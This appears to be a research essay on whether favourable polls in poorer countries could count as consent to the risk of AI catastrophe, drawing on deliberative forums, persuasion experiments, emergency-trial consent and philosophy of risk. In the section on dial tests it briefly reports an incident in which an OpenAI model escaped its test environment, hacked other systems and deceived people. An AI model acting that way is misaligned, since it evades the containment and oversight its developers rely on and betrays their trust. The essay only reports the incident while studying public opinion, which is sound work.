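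Fewer participants agreed after deliberation that AI would make people less lonely, so their views did not become more favourable on every question. In the 2023 forum, agreement with a similar statement about chatbots had risen by 6 to 11 points in Germany, Spain and the United States and stayed level in Brazil. The statements and the technology had changed between the two events, so the contrasting results may not reflect a difference between the publics.

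Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* covers the Indian part, where a baseline survey reached 1,068 people. Of the 570 in the treatment and control groups, only 271 completed the final survey, and those who dropped out may have been less interested. The largest rise in support, 17.9%, was for letting users choose and update what an AI remembers about them. Support fell for letting agents act on their own in ways that would not be transparent to the user.

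The forum provides little evidence about Indians who have never heard of AI. Large majorities of participants in the five countries had used AI before the forum began. Participants deliberated in English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic, which excluded Indians who speak only Tamil or Bengali.

Participants discussed how agents should interact with people and personalise their services, but again did not discuss catastrophe. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* describes their support for personalised AI and then turns to the company's plans, with "personal superintelligence on the horizon". Participants' approval of an assistant that remembers their preferences, provided they can switch this off, does not show what they think of superintelligence.

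A third forum, in November 2025, had 503 participants from India and the United States. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash as partners. Academics and non-profit organisations checked the reading material for balance, which gives some protection against the companies' influence but can't compensate for questions left out of the forum.

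Participants were wary of letting AI agents handle medical or financial tasks, but were more open to it with safeguards such as user approval before an action becomes final. This was the closest any of the three forums came to asking about acceptable risk. Users could not block a catastrophe the way they can refuse to approve a bank transfer.

Another of the lab's forums was about a law rather than a company's products. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that in October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about jobs, healthcare and housing. The forum's agenda did not cover catastrophe either.

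### Arguments about extinction

Experiments on extinction risk are mostly much shorter, and most took place in the United States. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal study in which about 570 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity largely powerless, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated it again.

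In the main round, with 500 people, the average estimate rose by only about 1.3 percentage points. Twenty per cent of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% did not change them. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, merely the claim that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Readers found it more compelling than most of the real arguments, and it raised estimates more than two of them did. Much of the change in estimates was probably noise of the kind Converse described, but over minutes instead of years.

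Counterarguments had a larger effect. In the first round, where each argument came with objections, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that people who hear both sides may end up less worried than they began.

A longer event had a larger effect. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard. Soares, who gave the talk, co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The audience's average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. It rose by 12 points among people who had heard a little about the subject and by 3 among those who had heard a great deal, but fell by 4 among the ten who called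 themselves experts.

People who choose to spend an evening on this topic are not typical, as their starting estimate shows. The event had no control group, and some attendees may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker. Kestin raised objections with Soares during the event, so the audience heard some counterarguments, though not a debate between two experts.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments in which people saw news headlines about AI causing catastrophe, its present harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms, which remained much greater. The participants were in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a research initiative of Zurich's universities. *Worries about AI are usually complements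 not substitutes*, an essay that quotes the findings, gives their number as 10,800.

The kind of information people receive seems to matter, as well as the amount. An appeal to expert opinion was the least effective of AI Impacts' arguments. One reader suggested this was because it gave 5% as an example of experts' estimates, which could reassure people whose own guess was higher. The median guess was 11%.

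*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the message-testing firm Engagious, had a similar result with American focus groups. In July, warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In August, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of it. Many were horrified, and catastrophe now seemed plausible to them. The firm changed other parts of the script at the same time, so the incident may not fully explain the change in their views.

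The July groups also supported six specific policies, such as government testing of AI systems, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This suggests that people can know what precautions they want without estimating the danger, and that making them more worried may not change what they want governments to do. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports a test of messages on 1,063 people. Extinction was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people.

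Little is known about how long these effects last. AI Impacts asked for the second estimate straight after the argument, and Kestin and Soares asked for theirs the same evening. Research on other subjects suggests that much of the effect would fade. Seth Hill and colleagues found in *How Quickly We Forget* (2013) that most of the persuasive effect of American political advertising wore off quickly, though some lasted at least six weeks in a presidential campaign.

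### Whether optimistic publics would react in the same way

Discussing AI products made both optimistic and sceptical publics more favourable. There seems to be no comparison of optimistic and sceptical publics for arguments about extinction, because most experiments have been in Western countries such as the United States, Britain and the Netherlands, where people were already sceptical.

Hearing the arguments for AI risk might or might not raise people's estimates of that risk in a country like Nigeria. Fewer people there have probably heard the arguments before, and at Harvard estimates rose most among people new to them. But people who like a technology tend to think it safe, so Nigerians might find the arguments less believable than Americans do. A deliberative poll would also include the arguments against worrying, and these made estimates fall in AI Impacts' first round.

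## Whether favourable opinion counts as consent

Pollsters have apparently never asked people in non-developer countries whether they would accept a stated risk of AI catastrophe. Suppose they surveyed a probability sample in every country, presented the arguments on both sides, and found that 60% say companies should go ahead even if there is a 1% chance that everyone dies. That would refute the claim that most of these people would reject the risk, but it wouldn't necessarily give anyone permission to impose it on them. About 4.5 billion adults live in non-developer countries, so about 1.8 billion of them would not have accepted the risk.

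### Consent, predicted consent and welfare

Someone could try to justify exposing a woman in Lagos to a risk by arguing that she agreed to it, that she would have agreed if asked, or that the exposure is good for her. A survey is useful for all three arguments, but more useful for some than for others.

A survey is weakest as a record of actual consent. Respondents can agree only for themselves, and they may not have done even that, since they were answering a hypothetical question and had no reason to think anyone would act on their answers. They also couldn't opt out of the risk, and Häggström cites the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's view that it is wrong to speak of informed consent when individuals have no right to opt out. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), a paper on how the public could report problems with AI systems already in use, describes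 the consent of the governed as a continuing process that people can revoke. People who accepted the risk in a survey could change their minds after an accident, but after a catastrophe it would be too late.

A good survey can predict how many people would accept a risk, but not which ones. If 60% of the sample accept it, about 60% of the people who weren't asked probably would too, so a company that presumed everyone's consent would be wrong about roughly two people in five.

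Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* examines other substitutes for asking people. Geoengineering is deliberate intervention in the climate, which Häggström considers perhaps the closest analogy to releasing superhuman AI. One substitute is implied consent, inferring agreement from what people chose in a similar situation. An AI company might cite Nigerians' use of chatbots as evidence of consent, or the fact that many people in poor countries favour nuclear power. Wong objects that this assumes people apply the same values in different areas of life and keep them over time. It also leaves the inference to experts, who end up deciding for everyone else.

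Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under specified conditions, but those conditions can determine the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk compares two versions in which people choose a social order without knowing their own place in it. John Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, while John Harsanyi thought they would maximise expected well-being. People following Harsanyi's reasoning could accept a small risk of extinction for a large enough gain, whereas those following Rawls's would give no weight to gains that leave the worst position unimproved. A survey of real people at least doesn't depend on which version a philosopher chooses.

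People's acceptance of AI is only modest evidence that a gamble on it would be good for them, because they know what they value but are poor judges of what AI will do. Even if something would benefit a person, that doesn't mean she has consented to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives the example of a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion. The law requires doctors to honour her refusal even though it endangers her health. Bostrom's case for accepting high risks concerns what is good for people, so even if he is right, it doesn't show that they have agreed.

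### Surveys in emergency medicine

American medical researchers already use surveys when they can't obtain consent. A patient whose heart has stopped can't agree to join a trial, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets researchers enrol such patients under strict conditions, including consulting the community first. The FDA states in its guidance that consultation is not community consent, and that neither can replace the individual's consent. Researchers must also tell patients about the trial as soon as feasible and let them leave it.

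Feldman, Hey and colleagues (2019), in *Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials*, collected surveys of 42,448 people about 27 of these trials. The share who approved depended on the question:

| What respondents approved | Share |
|---|---|
| Holding the trial in their community | 86.5% |
| Taking part themselves | 73.0% |
| Enrolling a family member | 68.6% |
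| Enrolling people without consent, in principle | 58.4% |

Not every survey asked every question, so differences between the respondents may explain some of the gap. Still, a researcher looking for support could have quoted the first figure, and an opponent could have quoted the last.

The people surveyed also differed from the people at risk. Men were about 66% of the patients enrolled but 43% of respondents, and African Americans were 29% of the patients with known race but 17% of American respondents. Approval was lower in surveys that included more men or more African Americans. Online surveys about AI have a similar flaw, since they miss people who are offline but would also be killed in a catastrophe.

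The FDA has never specified how much approval is enough. A review board decides, and it may approve a trial over local objections if it records its reasons. The trial must also offer its patients a prospect of direct benefit. No comparable board decides whether the world should accept the risk of an AI catastrophe, and nothing requires that the people exposed to that risk benefit.

### Majority decision about a risk nobody can escape

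If a risk can't be confined to the people who accept it, any decision about it will overrule somebody. Building advanced AI exposes some people to a danger they don't want, and banning it deprives others of cures they would have risked their lives for. Deciding by majority gives each person's wishes equal weight and overrules as few people as possible.

Horton, Reynolds and colleagues (2018), in *Solar Geoengineering and Democracy*, defend a similar view of proposals to reflect sunlight away from the Earth. They reject the argument that this technology is inherently incompatible with democracy, partly because they think democracy need not be deliberative to serve as a standard. Häggström also rejects an individual veto, which he thinks would have halted technological progress. But he argues that AI companies need the collective consent of the population, given through elections in which AI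 risk is a central issue and voters are well informed.

A favourable poll falls well short of consent. Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer argued that researchers must secure the global public's consent "in some appropriate form" before any large experiment on the climate. According to Wong, they later dropped informed consent as the model and asked instead for decisions by legitimate institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. It is also unclear which electorate should decide, since the US Congress doesn't represent Kenyans and the UN General Assembly gives Tuvalu the same vote as India.

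Majority rule is also easier to accept when the losers can try again. A majority that postponed advanced AI could reverse its decision five years later, although that would come too late for people who had died in the meantime. If a majority went ahead and the gamble failed, there would be no later vote.

Some philosophers would let a decision stand even without majority support. Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue in *Earned Consent* that the consent of states and citizens to solar geoengineering can be overridden because the climate is worsening and the response has been slow. The argument is weaker for AI, because refusing geoengineering would leave people exposed to a growing danger, whereas a pause in AI would mostly leave them as they are now. Bostrom would object that their present situation is also dangerous, since everyone eventually dies.

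### A claim against being put at risk

The opposing view is that each person has her own claim, which other people can't waive for her. If 60% of people accept the risk, they waive only their own claims.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights can be and still count as a violation. If any chance counts, every resident of a town could forbid everyone else to drive, and anyone living under a flight path could ground the planes. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

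One solution is a threshold below which a risk violates nobody's rights. Nozick doubted that a probability limit would be credible in a tradition that counts the theft of a pin as a violation, since that tradition has no lower limit for harms that are certain. A limit is also hard to set when a single decision affects everyone. Häggström would not object to a traffic manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of killing him. A chance of one in a million may also sound negligible, but for an AI that could kill all eight billion people it means

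8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000

expected deaths. He hesitates to rely on this calculation alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to strange conclusions.

Another solution is to allow risky activities but require compensation for the harm they cause. Endörfer expects compensation to play an important part in any compromise over highly beneficial activities, since prohibiting them would mean giving up a great deal. Compensation works for car accidents, but after human extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive it, so it would have to come beforehand, perhaps as a share of the profits. Sune Holm's *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* finds serious practical problems with both solutions and concludes that paralysis seems fatal to such a right unless someone can give an adequate account of the threshold.

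Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, tries to defend the right not to be put at risk by also counting the rights of those who impose risks. People would find it hard to live if they could never drive, which limits what their neighbours can demand of them. A company's claim to train a larger model seems less pressing, though patients waiting for a cure also have claims.

Hansson's solution is the most useful here. He holds that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right can be overridden if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, a driver endangers his neighbour, and in exchange the neighbour may drive and endanger him. People can also exchange different kinds of risks and benefits.

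Driving is acceptable because drivers impose similar risks on one another, but AI companies don't have the same excuse. A Kenyan may legally train a frontier model, but she can't afford the chips, so she imposes no comparable risk on people in San Francisco. The exchange could be fair to her only if she received enough of the benefits. A catastrophe would kill Kenyans and Californians alike, so any unfairness lies in who benefits and who decides. On this view, a survey could provide evidence of whether people find the terms fair, but it couldn't waive anyone's claim.

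### Why people might refuse

Suppose instead that most people surveyed refused. They might think that the risk is too large, that their share of the benefits is too small, or that the decision is not the companies' to make.

Someone could refuse consent because of the size of the risk alone. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgments, notes that many frameworks for governing risk would class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". A person who refuses for this reason would still refuse if the companies gave her country half their profits.

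Many officials in poorer countries complain about how AI's benefits are shared. Outlook Business' *Global South Must Build Its Own Multilingual AI Models* reports that Amitabh Kant, a former head of the Indian government's policy think tank, warned at the 2026 summit in New Delhi that AI could deepen inequality without deliberate policy choices. He was concerned that countries in the Global South supply much of the data for training AI but may be unable to afford what companies make with it. Kant wanted more AI, but on better terms.

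Having no say is a separate grievance. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West object that AI technologists are setting society's tolerance for risk themselves, without democratic deliberation. Devex's coverage of the summit reports the hope that meeting in the Global South would help stop a handful of countries from setting the rules for everyone. Someone with this complaint might accept a 1% risk that her country had voted for but reject a much smaller one that a foreign company chose for her.

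Pollsters could separate these reasons by changing one feature of the gamble at a time. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of people accept a 1% risk when the profits stay abroad and their country has no vote. If acceptance rises to 60% when the risk falls to 0.01%, to 50% when most countries must approve, but only to 35% when every country shares the profits, then a share of the profits matters much less to people than safety or a say in the decision.

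People's reasons for refusing would affect what critics can conclude. A ban makes sense if people refuse because the risk is too large. If they refuse because they would gain too little, sharing the profits might satisfy them, and if they object to having no say, they might want a binding vote. Existing surveys give only hints about these reasons. Among AXA's respondents who worried about AI, few were mainly worried about unequal investment between regions, and people in all five non-developer countries in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment preferred international rules.

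### Speaking for people in poorer countries

Payal Arora, a digital anthropologist at Utrecht University, criticises the West's pessimism about technology. "Pessimism is a privilege for those who can afford to live in despair," she told the Rockefeller Foundation, citing "survey after survey" showing optimism in the Global South. *'Fear is a privilege'*, an interview by Abdelsattar (2025), contrasts existential dread in Silicon Valley and Brussels with the hope that people in Jakarta and rural Kenya place in digital technology.

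The charge is partly fair. Torres predicts how the world would vote on superintelligence largely from American polls, and the surveys about a pause come mainly from rich Western countries. Cremer and Kemp, who study existential risk, make a similar criticism of their own field in *Democratising Risk* (2024). They argue that its dominant approach refers to humanity as a whole but doesn't represent most people's values. However, they are criticising a definition of existential risk as the loss of vast future value, which rests on unusual ethical assumptions. People outside the West also don't want their children to die, and that concern doesn't depend on those assumptions.

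Arora's surveys don't support her case against people who urge caution about catastrophe. The polls mostly concern everyday products, and samples that include villagers and people offline show much less enthusiasm. In *The privilege of pessimism* (2025), Arora accepts that fears about new technology are legitimate, but her examples are surveillance and control, not extinction.

Some people in poorer countries also advocate caution. The Government of India's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards* describes a summit session on how developing economies could shape safety standards instead of remaining "rule-takers". People also don't need a mandate to warn others of a danger. Fortune (2026) reported that Stuart Russell called it a "total dereliction of duty" for governments to let companies gamble with everyone's lives. That is a claim about what governments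 owe people, and he would need survey evidence only if he added that most Indians agreed with him.

Companies are also accused of treating optimism in poorer countries as permission. No major AI company seems to have made that argument outright, but Meta came fairly close when it moved from its 2024 forum's support for personalised AI to its own plans for superintelligence, which the participants had not discussed.

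Governments make the bolder statements. According to the Atlantic Council, S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's technology ministry, called AI probably the last chance for countries of the Global South to grow rich before they grow old, and "a wave the Global South has to ride." As an official of an elected government, he has a better right to speak for Indians than a foreign company does, but he was talking about prosperity, not a chance of extinction. Derechos Digitales (2026), a Latin American digital rights group, complains that the declaration from the New Delhi summit left little room to discuss what role people want AI to have.

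Krishnan says poorer countries have to ride the wave, and Arora says people there see no choice but to be hopeful. If they are right, people there accept AI out of need. That alone doesn't make their consent invalid, since a patient with a fatal disease can validly consent to dangerous surgery when nothing else would save her. Her consent would be more doubtful if the surgeon had a safer treatment and offered it only to patients who also agreed to the dangerous one. AI companies didn't cause poverty in Nigeria or India, but they could offer people there better medical and teaching tools without asking them to accept the risks of superintelligence.
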